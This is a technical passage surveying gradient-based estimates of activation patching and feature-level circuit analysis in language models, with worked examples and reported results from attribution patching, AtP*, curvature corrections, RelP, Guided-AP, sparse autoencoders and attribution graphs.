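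Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which holds for slopes but not in general for ratios of finite changes. The ratios do multiply correctly in a chain of functions that each take one input. The rule fails when a nonlinear step combines several quantities, because the result then depends on the order in which the program groups them.

Leino and colleagues propose a version of implementation invariance for hidden units. Under this axiom, a unit must have the same score in two networks if its activation is the same on every input and the output depends on it in the same way. Their influence measure satisfies the axiom, and so does conductance, because both factors in its integral are the same in the two networks.

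Dhamdhere and colleagues show how DeepLIFT and LRP violate it, using a network whose output is the product of two hidden units that both rise from 0 to 1. Both methods give each unit ½ by symmetry. Replacing the second unit with two identical units, each equal to the second unit's square root, leaves the product unchanged. But both methods now give each of the three units ⅓ by symmetry, so the first unit loses a third of its score although it hasn't changed. With conductance, the first unit keeps its score of ½, and the two new units get ¼ each.

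Even conductance can depend on how a programmer writes the network if the path runs along a corner of the function, where the slope isn't defined. For example, if both units in min(h1, h2) rise together from 0 to 1, they are always equal, so the whole path lies on a corner. Software usually treats the ReLU's slope as 0 when its input is exactly 0. Conductance then gives all the credit to h1 if the program computes the minimum as h1 − ReLU(h1 − h2), but to h2 if it computes h2 − ReLU(h2 − h1).

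## How well do gradients predict the effect of patching?

Conductance and DeepLIFT divide a change in the output among the units. Many researchers who study language models instead use gradients to predict what activation patching would find, because running it on every unit takes too long. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. Patching each of them would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one pair of prompts. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects from three passes.

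### One slope for the whole change

Suppose a unit has activation a on the original prompt and a′ on the reference prompt. Its noising effect is F(a) − F(a′), with the rest of the network running on the original prompt. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor series:

F(a) − F(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · ∂F/∂a,

where the slope is the one at a. If the activation is a list of numbers, such as the output of an attention head, the program multiplies each number's change by its slope and adds up the products.

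A forward pass on the reference prompt gives a′ for every unit, a forward pass on the original prompt gives a, and a backward pass from the original run gives all the slopes. Multiplying each unit's change in activation by its slope gives the estimated effect. Molchanov and colleagues used the same formula for pruning, with zero in place of the reference activation. To estimate denoising, we take the slopes from the reference run instead of the original run.

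In the small network, the reference activations are all 0, so the estimates equal gradient times activation and again match the effect of patching each unit alone. The estimates become inaccurate when a patch is large enough to pass a bend in the function. Suppose we treat the sum s = h1 + h2 as one unit, which is 2 at x = 1 and 0 at the reference. Replacing 2 with 0 is the same as removing h1 and h2 together, so the true effect is 1. But the slope at s = 2 is 0, so the estimate is 2 · 0 = 0. In denoising, the slope at s = 0 is 1, so the estimate is 2, twice the true effect.

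### How close the estimates come

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared gradient-based estimates of patching effects with measured effects in a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. The units were edges. An edge is one component's output as received by one particular later component, so patching it leaves the other recipients unaffected. The estimates agreed weakly with the measurements, with an R² of 0.27, meaning that a straight line through the points accounted for 27% of the variation.

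The estimates were noisy rather than generally too large. Syed and colleagues take the fitted line's slope of 0.531 to mean that the method makes edges look about twice as important as they are, but the slope alone doesn't show that. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02, and the estimates varied about as much as the measured effects did.

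Gradients overestimated the effect of patching some edges. For one of these edges, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its original value to its reference value. The output changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so extrapolating from the initial slope gave too large an estimate of the total change.

The ranking was useful despite the noise, because an estimate can be wrong by half and still put an edge on the right side of a cut-off. Earlier researchers had identified by hand the edges that matter for three tasks. On two of them, the estimates separated those edges from the rest better than ACDC, an automatic search that patches edges one at a time and deletes those with little effect. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the hand-identified set had estimates above 0.25 in absolute value. On the documentation task, filtering the edges with attribution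 patching and then running ACDC on the remainder worked better than using the estimates alone.

### Output scores with no slope

Gradient estimates are useless for some output scores, such as the KL divergence between the patched and the intact model. This divergence is never negative and is 0 when nothing is patched, so the intact model is at a minimum, where the gradient is 0. Every unit therefore gets an estimate of 0. Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by using scores such as the difference between two logits.

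The average loss of a fully trained model has nearly the same problem. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) used gradients to estimate how much the loss of Pythia-70M would change if each of its six layers were fixed at its mean activation. The estimates had a correlation of 0.05 with the measured changes and were 10 to 100 times too small. In five tiny transformers trained to match brackets, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and was negative in three of them.

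McCann attributes this to the small, noisy gradients near a minimum of the loss. We can give a more exact reason for a layer whose output weights and constants are trained. Moving an activation slightly towards its mean is the same as shrinking it slightly and adding a constant. If shrinking or shifting the layer's output lowered the average loss, training would already have made that change. At a true minimum, a small move towards the mean therefore has no first-order effect on the average loss, although moving all the way to the mean may raise it a lot.

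McCann recommends integrated gradients, which reached a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects of patching on Pythia-70M, using 32 steps. A high correlation is mostly to be expected, because completeness makes the integral along the path of a patch equal to the patch's exact effect. The comparison also covered only six layers and eight passages of text.

### The same method on two robot models

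Gradients may predict the effect of patching well in one model but not in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by using a synonym, deleting the text or reversing a direction like "left". They then patched layers in the part of each model that generates movements. The output score was the error in the predicted movement.

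The correlation between the gradient estimates and the measured effects of patching was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7. For π0.5 it was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the instruction reversed a direction, the estimates for four π0.5 layers were slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were strongly negative.

Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so the sign error isn't the whole problem. Attribution patching also underestimated the effects of the earliest layers. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest this is because changes there pass through more nonlinear steps before reaching the output. That can't be the full explanation either, since GR00T N1.7 also has early layers. The two models differ in many ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference is responsible. Before relying on the estimates in a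 new model, a researcher would have to patch some of its units and compare the measured effects with the estimates.

### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for units with large measured effects but low estimated effects in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. One common cause was saturated attention. An attention head uses the softmax function to convert how strongly its query matches the key at each position into a weight between 0 and 1. When one match is much stronger than the others, its weight is close to 1 and barely changes if the strength of the matches changes slightly.

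If only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of z, the strength of that key's match. Suppose z is 6 on the original prompt and −2 with the reference key. The key's attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at z = 6 is about 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate is a drop of 8 · 0.0025, or 0.02. The estimate is too small by a factor of more than 40.

Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the patched attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the network. If A_k is the original weight on position k and A′_k is the weight after patching a query, the estimate becomes

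Σ_k (A_k − A′_k) · ∂F/∂A_k.

A key affects the attention weights of several queries, so its estimate also sums over those queries. Recomputing the attention weights for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The same idea fixes the estimate for s in the small network. If we compute the capped sum exactly, we find that it falls from 1 to 0. F has a slope of 1 with respect to the capped sum, so the estimate is now 1, which is correct.

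### Effects that nearly cancel

The other cause was cancellation between a unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the slopes that pass through that layer and computing a new estimate for every unit. It then averages the absolute values of each unit's estimates. Suppose a model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect of −0.9 runs through a single later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. These add up to 1.1, which GradDrop divides by 11 instead of 12 to make up for the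 zero, so the score is 0.1.

The score matches the true effect only by coincidence, but the important change is that the unit no longer ranks near the bottom. GradDrop can also raise the score of a unit whose effects cancel completely, but patching that unit afterwards will reveal the mistake.

The extra backward passes are most useful when a researcher studies a single pair of prompts. Near-perfect cancellation depends on the prompt, so a unit missed on one pair will often show up in an average over many pairs. For single pairs, Kramár and colleagues recommend combining GradDrop with the softmax correction, a method they call AtP\*. Over many pairs, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention units and plain attribution patching for neurons.

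### Checking the candidates and finding missed units

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to choose which units to patch. They patch one unit at a time, starting with the largest estimate. This shows which estimates were too high, but it misses any important unit whose estimate is so low that they never patch it.

Patching random subsets of the remaining units can reveal units that were missed. Each remaining unit enters a subset with probability p, and the program patches the whole subset at once. After patching many subsets, the program subtracts the average effect of the subsets without a given unit from the average effect of the subsets with it. If effects add up, the difference estimates that unit's own effect. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, such as "with 99% confidence, no remaining unit has an effect larger than this".

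Interactions between units bias this test. In the small network, patching h1 alone has no effect. But subsets that contain h1 also contain h2 with probability p, and patching both has an effect of 1. The difference between the averages for h1 is therefore p instead of 0. Using small subsets (a low p) keeps the bias low, but the test then needs more of them.

Attribution patching found the most important units with fewer forward passes than the alternatives Kramár and colleagues tried, such as patching units in random subsets or in blocks. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. The experiments tested whether important units appeared early in the ranking, not whether the estimated effects were the right size, and they covered only small units, such as neurons and parts of attention heads. Kramár and colleagues are less sure that gradients work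 for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change, and suggest patching those directly. This is usually practical because networks have few layers, and the results for Pythia-70M and π0.5 support the advice.

### Estimating the error from curvature

AtP\* targets two particular failures. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a correction for curvature in general, by adding the second-order term of the Taylor series. Let d = a − a′, let g be the list of slopes at a, and let H be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how each slope changes as each number in the activation changes. Then

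F(a) − F(a′) = d·g − ½ dᵀHd + remainder.

Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term, d·g, and drops the Hessian term and the remainder. If H changes at a rate of at most L along the path from a to a′, the remainder is at most L|d|³/6. The Hessian term is therefore the main error for small patches.

H would be very large for a long activation, but the formula only needs the product Hd. A program can compute g, take its dot product with d to get a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to the activation to get Hd. The dot product of d and Hd is then dᵀHd. Including the forward pass, this takes about three times as long as an ordinary backward pass.

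The size of the Hessian term divided by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score:

R = |½ dᵀHd| / |d·g|.

Curvature hardly affects the estimate when R is close to 0, but the error may be as large as the estimate when R is near 1. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's R was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

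Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of them, including 89% of those with a relative error above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged estimates had an error that large, so the score raises many false alarms. It is still much better than flagging at random, since these figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates had an error that large.

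### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function is a poor guide to the error in its gradient estimate. The curvature of the final output was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own function, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Using the neuron's own curvature to correct the estimates gave errors above 750%, far worse than leaving them uncorrected. Most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond to the change.

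Zhang and Wang conclude that earlier remedies, including AtP\*, are incomplete because they use only local curvature. This is too harsh on the softmax correction, which computes the softmax exactly rather than approximating its curvature. A measurement on neurons also can't show whether the correction works for queries and keys. The result does explain why the correction can't be enough on its own, since it still treats the rest of the network as linear.

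The unit's own activation function still matters when choosing where to score the unit. The Hessian correction reduced the error by 56% to 67% for neurons scored before their activation function, but by only 2% to 7% for neurons scored after it. Kramár and colleagues score neurons after the function because the output is then closer to a linear function of the activation, while the result of real patching is the same either way.

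### Correcting in several steps

The Hessian term can overshoot when a patch is large. The multi-step version divides the path from a to a′ into K equal steps and recomputes the slopes and the Hessian term at the start of each. With a_k = a − (k/K)d, the estimate is

Σ_k [ d·g(a_k)/K − ½ dᵀH(a_k)d/K² ], for k = 0 to K − 1.

The limit on the remainder shrinks by a factor of K², so doubling the number of steps makes it four times smaller.

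The next table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. Zhang and Wang thought integrated gradients required too much computation for the larger Llama model.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
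| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction cut the error by 82% on the indirect-object task but by only 8% on factual recall. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error.

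Curvature does not easily explain the large errors that remain. Both the multi-step correction and integrated gradients approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller, yet on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, both level off at nearly the same high error. On Pythia-410M, the error was still above 17% with about 40 backward passes per head. Either the curvature is so strong that dozens of steps are too few, or something else makes the estimates differ from the measurements.

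### Sharp corners and the cost of a correction

The proof requires H to change smoothly. This assumption is reasonable for the activation functions in most current language models, which are smooth versions of the ReLU. It fails in the small network because min(s, 1) has a sharp corner at s = 1 and is straight everywhere else. At s = 2 the slope and the second derivative are both 0, so the corrected estimate is still 0. The reliability score is 0 divided by 0. Zhang and Wang treat a score as infinite whenever the first-order estimate is 0, so their method would flag s but couldn't correct the estimate.

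Taking several steps helps even here. With five steps, the program evaluates the slope at s = 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 and gets 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each step covers 0.4, so the estimate is 0.8. The improvement comes entirely from evaluating the slope repeatedly, since the second derivative is 0 at all five points. Near a corner, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K instead of 1/K².

A more serious objection to the one-step correction is the amount of computation it requires. Each unit needs its own Hessian-vector product, because one product for all units together would mix in their interactions. But anyone who can run a separate computation for each unit can patch the unit instead. Patching takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect, while the correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes and gives an approximation. Zhang and Wang stress the computation saved over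 integrated gradients, which they put at about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more, but exact patching is harder to improve on.

In GPT-2, correcting only the heads flagged as unreliable gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. But computing the reliability score R already requires the Hessian term, which is the one-step correction. Selective correction therefore saves compute only if the scores come from elsewhere, such as earlier prompts, or if the next step is the multi-step correction, which takes more compute. This work is mainly useful for explaining where the errors arise.

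### Replacing the slopes with relevance rules

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes relevance patching, which keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. In practice, the program holds certain quantities fixed during the backward pass and needs no additional passes.

- In the activation function GELU, which multiplies x by a number Φ(x) between 0 and 1, it holds Φ(x) fixed. The multiplier becomes the output divided by the input, instead of the slope.
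- In LayerNorm, it holds fixed the number that divides the residual stream.
- In an attention head, it holds the attention weights fixed.
- Where the network multiplies two activations together, it halves the coefficient so as not to count the same relevance twice.

These rules address noisy gradients and the errors from LayerNorm and activation functions. On 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching in eight models. RelP improved most on attribution patching in the residual stream and the MLP outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP, though a few extreme values can strongly influence such a correlation. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was visibly wrong at the first MLP layer, where RelP did much better.

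RelP made less difference for attention outputs. Its attention rule also holds the attention weights fixed, so queries and keys get no score, because they can affect the output only by changing those weights. AtP\* recomputes the weights, so RelP can't replace it for finding out why a head attends to a particular word.

The small network illustrates the advantages and disadvantages of using a ratio instead of a slope. If we treat the cap as a single function, its output is 1 and its input is 2, so the multiplier is 0.5. Writing the cap with a ReLU, as in the earlier calculation for layer-wise relevance propagation, would give 0 instead. The table compares the estimates for three patches at x = 1.

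| Patch | True effect | Attribution patching | Five-step correction | Cap recomputed exactly | Ratio in place of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s from 2 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| s from 2 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| h1 from 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The ratio is correct when the patch sets s to 0, because it is the slope of the straight line from 0 to the current value, but it is wrong when the patch sets s to 1. The ratio also gives h1 a score of 0.5, which is the unit's Shapley value and conductance but not the effect of patching it alone. RelP's coefficients depend only on the original prompt, so they don't change with how far the reference activation moves a unit.

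### Learning the errors from exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents Guided-AP, a method that patches some units exactly and uses the results to correct the gradient estimates for the others. It makes no assumption about what causes the errors in those estimates. It works if the errors are similar across units, or across prompts for the same unit.

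On a single prompt, the errors of gradient estimates often have the same sign. Guided-AP first patches a small sample that includes units with large and small estimates, and records the error of each estimate. It adds the median error to the estimates of all the units it hasn't patched. If the errors in the sample are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.9, the median is 0.03, while one unusual unit raises the mean to 0.21. Guided-AP then uses the rest of its budget to patch the units with the largest estimates.

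The test on Gemma-2-9B used 256 exact measurements for each layer of 14,336 neurons. The baseline used the same computing time to patch as many of the top-ranked neurons as possible, with no correction for the rest. Guided-AP's average error was lower than the baseline's by 17% on the indirect-object task, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on factual recall. The sample has to include ordinary units. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the top-ranked neurons instead, the average error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks compared with no correction.

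This correction improves the estimated sizes of effects more than their ranking. Adding the same number to all the unpatched units doesn't change their order, and both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction is therefore mainly useful for estimating how much thousands of minor neurons contribute, rather than for finding the top ten.

Guided-AP can also learn a separate correction for each unit from earlier prompts on the same task. For factual recall in two Qwen models, this reduced the error in attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79%, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. On the indirect-object task, however, the corrections raised the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. The earlier measurements had concentrated on heads with large estimates, so a head's recorded errors came mostly from prompts on which its estimate was unusually large. Where the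 corrections did help, Zhang and colleagues project that learning them would save computation overall only after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had lower errors than the Hessian corrections and integrated gradients at the settings tested. Its advantage over plain patching depends on how the errors are spread across neurons. For subject-verb agreement, patching the 32 top-ranked neurons per layer reduced the total error to 1% of the total effect in 0.43 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.25 seconds. For factual recall, reaching 1% by patching alone took 5,664 neurons and almost 22 seconds per layer, while Guided-AP reached 1.2% in 1.3 seconds.

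## What changes when the units are learned features?

Gradients can estimate the effect of every neuron in a language model, but a list of important neurons explains little if nobody can tell what those neurons respond to. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

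Suppose two neurons store three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If only one concept is present at a time, later layers can tell the three apart. But the first neuron is active for two of the concepts, so its attribution doesn't show which one mattered. The third concept is spread over both neurons, so removing one neuron removes only part of the concept.

### Rewriting an activation

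Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find such directions. Let x be the list of numbers that forms an activation, for example the residual stream at one word. The autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b,

where fᵢ is the activation of latent i, vᵢ is its direction, with length 1, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training sets the weights W, the constants b and c, and the directions, which together form the dictionary. It minimises

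‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second pushes most latents to zero, and a larger λ pushes harder. Because the two terms conflict, the reconstruction is never perfect, and the full equation needs an error term ε:

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε.

Other autoencoders replace the ReLU with a different rule for which latents become active. TopK keeps the k largest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps every score above a threshold, and each latent has its own threshold.

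In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M with 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Crowdworkers rated the latents significantly more interpretable than neurons.

### The score of a latent

Attribution patching carries over to latents with one application of the chain rule. Let g be the gradient of the output score F with respect to x. Raising fᵢ by a small amount δ moves x by δvᵢ and so changes F by about δ(g · vᵢ). The slope of F with respect to the latent is therefore g · vᵢ, the gradient projected on the latent's direction. If the latent's activation is fᵢ on the original input and fᵢ′ on the reference, its score is

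(fᵢ − fᵢ′)(g · vᵢ).

For zero ablation, this is gradient times activation. The error has no direction of its own, but it is part of the activation, so its score is g · (ε − ε′). Adding up all the scores gives

Σᵢ (fᵢ − fᵢ′)(g · vᵢ) + g · (ε − ε′) = g · (x − x′),

because the constant b cancels. This total is the attribution-patching estimate for the whole activation, and it doesn't depend on the dictionary. A different dictionary only divides the same total differently between the latents and the error.

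A program has to hold the error ε fixed while it computes these slopes. If it recalculated ε as x − x̂, ε would cancel any change a latent made to x̂, so x would stay the same and every latent would get a slope of 0.

### Two latents and an error

In the small network, the activation x can be the list of the three units, (h1, h2, h3), which is (1, 1, 2) at the input and (0, 0, 0) at the baseline. Suppose an autoencoder has two latents, with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and b = 0. With λ = 0.8, the latent activations that minimise the loss at the input are 1 and 1.6. The reconstruction is then (0.6, 0.8, 1.6), which leaves an error of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). At the baseline, both latents and the error are 0.

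| Part | Its share of (1, 1, 2) | Attribution patching | Effect of setting it to 0 | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Latent 2 | (0, 0, 1.6) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Error | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum | (1, 1, 2) | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients here uses a path along which all three parts shrink to zero together. The average slopes along that path are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.25, the same as for conductance, and the scores add up to the total change in F.

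Latent 1 covers most of both h1 and h2, so removing it lowers F by 0.4, although removing either neuron alone doesn't change F. The plain gradient still gives latent 1 a score of 0 because of the cap. The error also contains some of h1 and h2, so it acts as a partial backup. When latent 1 is removed, the error still contributes 0.6 to the capped sum, which keeps F from falling further.

Without the error, the features account for 0.3 of the 0.5 increase in F. The error makes up only 6% of the activation's squared length but accounts for 40% of the change in the output. This can happen because the autoencoder's training objective penalises the size of the error but not its effect on the output, so a small error can lie in a direction to which the output is very sensitive.

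Real autoencoders show the same mismatch. Marks and colleagues measured how much Pythia-70M's loss rose when they replaced an activation with its reconstruction. One autoencoder for the residual stream explained 96% of the variance, but using its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.58. An autoencoder for an attention layer explained 83%, and using its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.01. One reason for the difference is that an attention layer supplies only one of the many contributions to the residual stream.

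### Sparse feature circuits

A sparse feature circuit is a small set of latents and errors, with the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour of the model. To find one, Marks and colleagues rewrite activations throughout the model as latents plus errors. Every latent at every word position becomes a node, and so does every error. They estimate each node's effect on the output score, average over many inputs, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. They use matched prompts where these exist and zero ablation where they don't. (They define an effect as the patched output minus the original one, so their signs are the reverse of those used here.)

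They score the connections in a similar way. For an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d, with the sign convention used here, the estimate is

(u − u′) · ∂d/∂u · ∂F/∂d,

where ∂d/∂u leaves out any influence that passes through another node between the two.

The plain gradient estimated most effects accurately but underestimated those in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients with ten steps. Nodes in the same layer can share these steps, but each later layer needs its own because its nodes depend on those in earlier layers. The extra computation therefore grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network.

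Their main test was agreement between subject and verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to be singular. They ablated everything outside the circuit to its mean and measured faithfulness as

(F(circuit) − F(nothing)) / (F(whole model) − F(nothing)),

where each F is an average over prompts and "nothing" means that every node is ablated. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour of Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so for the larger Gemma-2-2B. With neurons as units, explaining half of it took about 1,500 and 50,000.

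The comparison favours the circuits, because an error node is a list of numbers and can carry far more information than one neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, the model's performance fell severely. It fell less when they removed those of the attention and MLP layers. The tests also left out the first third of each circuit, where nodes tend to respond to particular words that didn't recur in the test prompts.

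To read a circuit by hand, they raised the threshold until few nodes remained. The circuit for Pythia-70M had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start or end of the clause between subject and verb, and later ones promoted the matching verb form. This is a plausible account of how the model handles the sentence, but it comes from nodes that explain only about a fifth of the behaviour.

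In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues used the labels people gave to latents to repair a classifier. They first trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. On a balanced test set, the Pythia classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time. Its circuit contained 67 latents, and the researchers judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, mostly because those latents responded to gender. Setting the 55 to zero raised the accuracy to 88.5%, and then retraining the final layer on the same biased data raised it to 93.1%. Setting 55 random latents to zero had almost no effect.

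The neurons in the corresponding circuit were too hard to interpret for anyone to make such a choice. Even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender signal, removing them gave only 75.5%. This is good evidence that latents are more useful than neurons when a person has to decide which units to remove, but it doesn't test whether the scores divide credit correctly.

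### Attribution graphs

The features of a sparse autoencoder describe an activation, but not the nonlinear step that produced it. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore use transcoders. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output, so its features replace the layer's neurons. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

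Replacing all the MLP layers in this way produces a replacement model. The largest one for an 18-layer language model was tested on prompts where the original was right but not highly confident, and it chose the same next word as the original on half of them. Since reconstruction errors can build up from layer to layer, Ameisen and colleagues make a local replacement model for each prompt they study, which differs from the general one in two ways.

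- At every layer and position, it adds the transcoder's error on that prompt as a fixed term.
- Like relevance patching, it freezes the attention weights (the attention patterns) and the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide.

With these quantities frozen, each feature has a linear effect on the input of later features. If a source feature s has activation a_s, its edge to a target feature t is

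A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where w is the slope of the target's input score with respect to the source's activation, along all routes that don't pass through another feature. The target's input score is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose one source has activation 2 and weight 0.5, and another has activation 1 and weight −0.3. Their edges are 1 and −0.3, so the target's score is 0.7. If its threshold is 0.5, it is active with an activation of 0.7.

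The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, counting both direct influence and influence through other nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group similar ones by hand.

One graph shows how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote features for saying D, A and G in the right positions, which in turn promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes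 a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of features and add the results to the graphs.

The local replacement model always gives exactly the same output as the original model because the error terms correct any difference, so matching outputs are not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues test this separately by changing feature activations in the original model, usually to the negative of their original values, and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

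The results mostly agreed with the graphs in direction but not always in detail. On the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate groups of features for the last digit and for the rough size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

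These tests also froze the attention patterns, so they can't detect effects that the graph misses by freezing them. A graph's faithfulness depends on whether the transcoder's features work like the neurons they replace, how much of the result comes from unexplained errors, and whether changes in attention matter for the prompt.

### Latents that switch on and off

Removing the first source in the example above lowers the target's score from 0.7 to −0.3. This fall of 1 matches the edge, but the target's activation falls by only 0.7 because the target switches off. An intervention can also switch on a feature that was inactive, and a graph of the originally active features has no node for that feature.

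Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens with TopK autoencoders. He set one active latent to zero at a time and ran the model on to the next layer, where a second autoencoder selected its latents. On five public pairs of autoencoders for small Pythia models, zeroing a latent changed the selection in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing its activation by only 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25%.

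A TopK autoencoder can turn small changes in scores into large changes in activations. Suppose it keeps the top two of three latents, whose scores are 5, 1.2 and 1.1. The activations are 5, 1.2 and 0. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1, the third latent replaces the second, and the activations become 5, 0 and 1.2. A graph that keeps the selection fixed would predict 5, 1.1 and 0, and miss almost the entire change.

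Li found that when the selection changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. On one pair for Pythia-70M, the fixed-selection prediction had a median error of 74% of the true change. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all latents and then reapplies the TopK rule. Its median error was 12%.

The problem is much smaller with a ReLU, where a latent's activation reaches zero without a jump. In a comparable pair of ReLU autoencoders, the fixed-selection prediction had an error of only 7.5%. JumpReLU, which Ameisen and colleagues use, also makes activations jump at a threshold, but Li didn't test it, so we can't assume the TopK figures apply to it.

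A graph with a fixed selection can still describe how the active latents combine on the original prompt, but it does not reliably predict which latents will be active after one is removed. The simplest way to find out is to run the next layer again. On a graphics processor, this took 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

Predicting the latents better did not help predict the model's output. Li wrote the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured the preference for the right verb form in agreement sentences. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the fixed selection, and 0.237 for a baseline that assumed no change.

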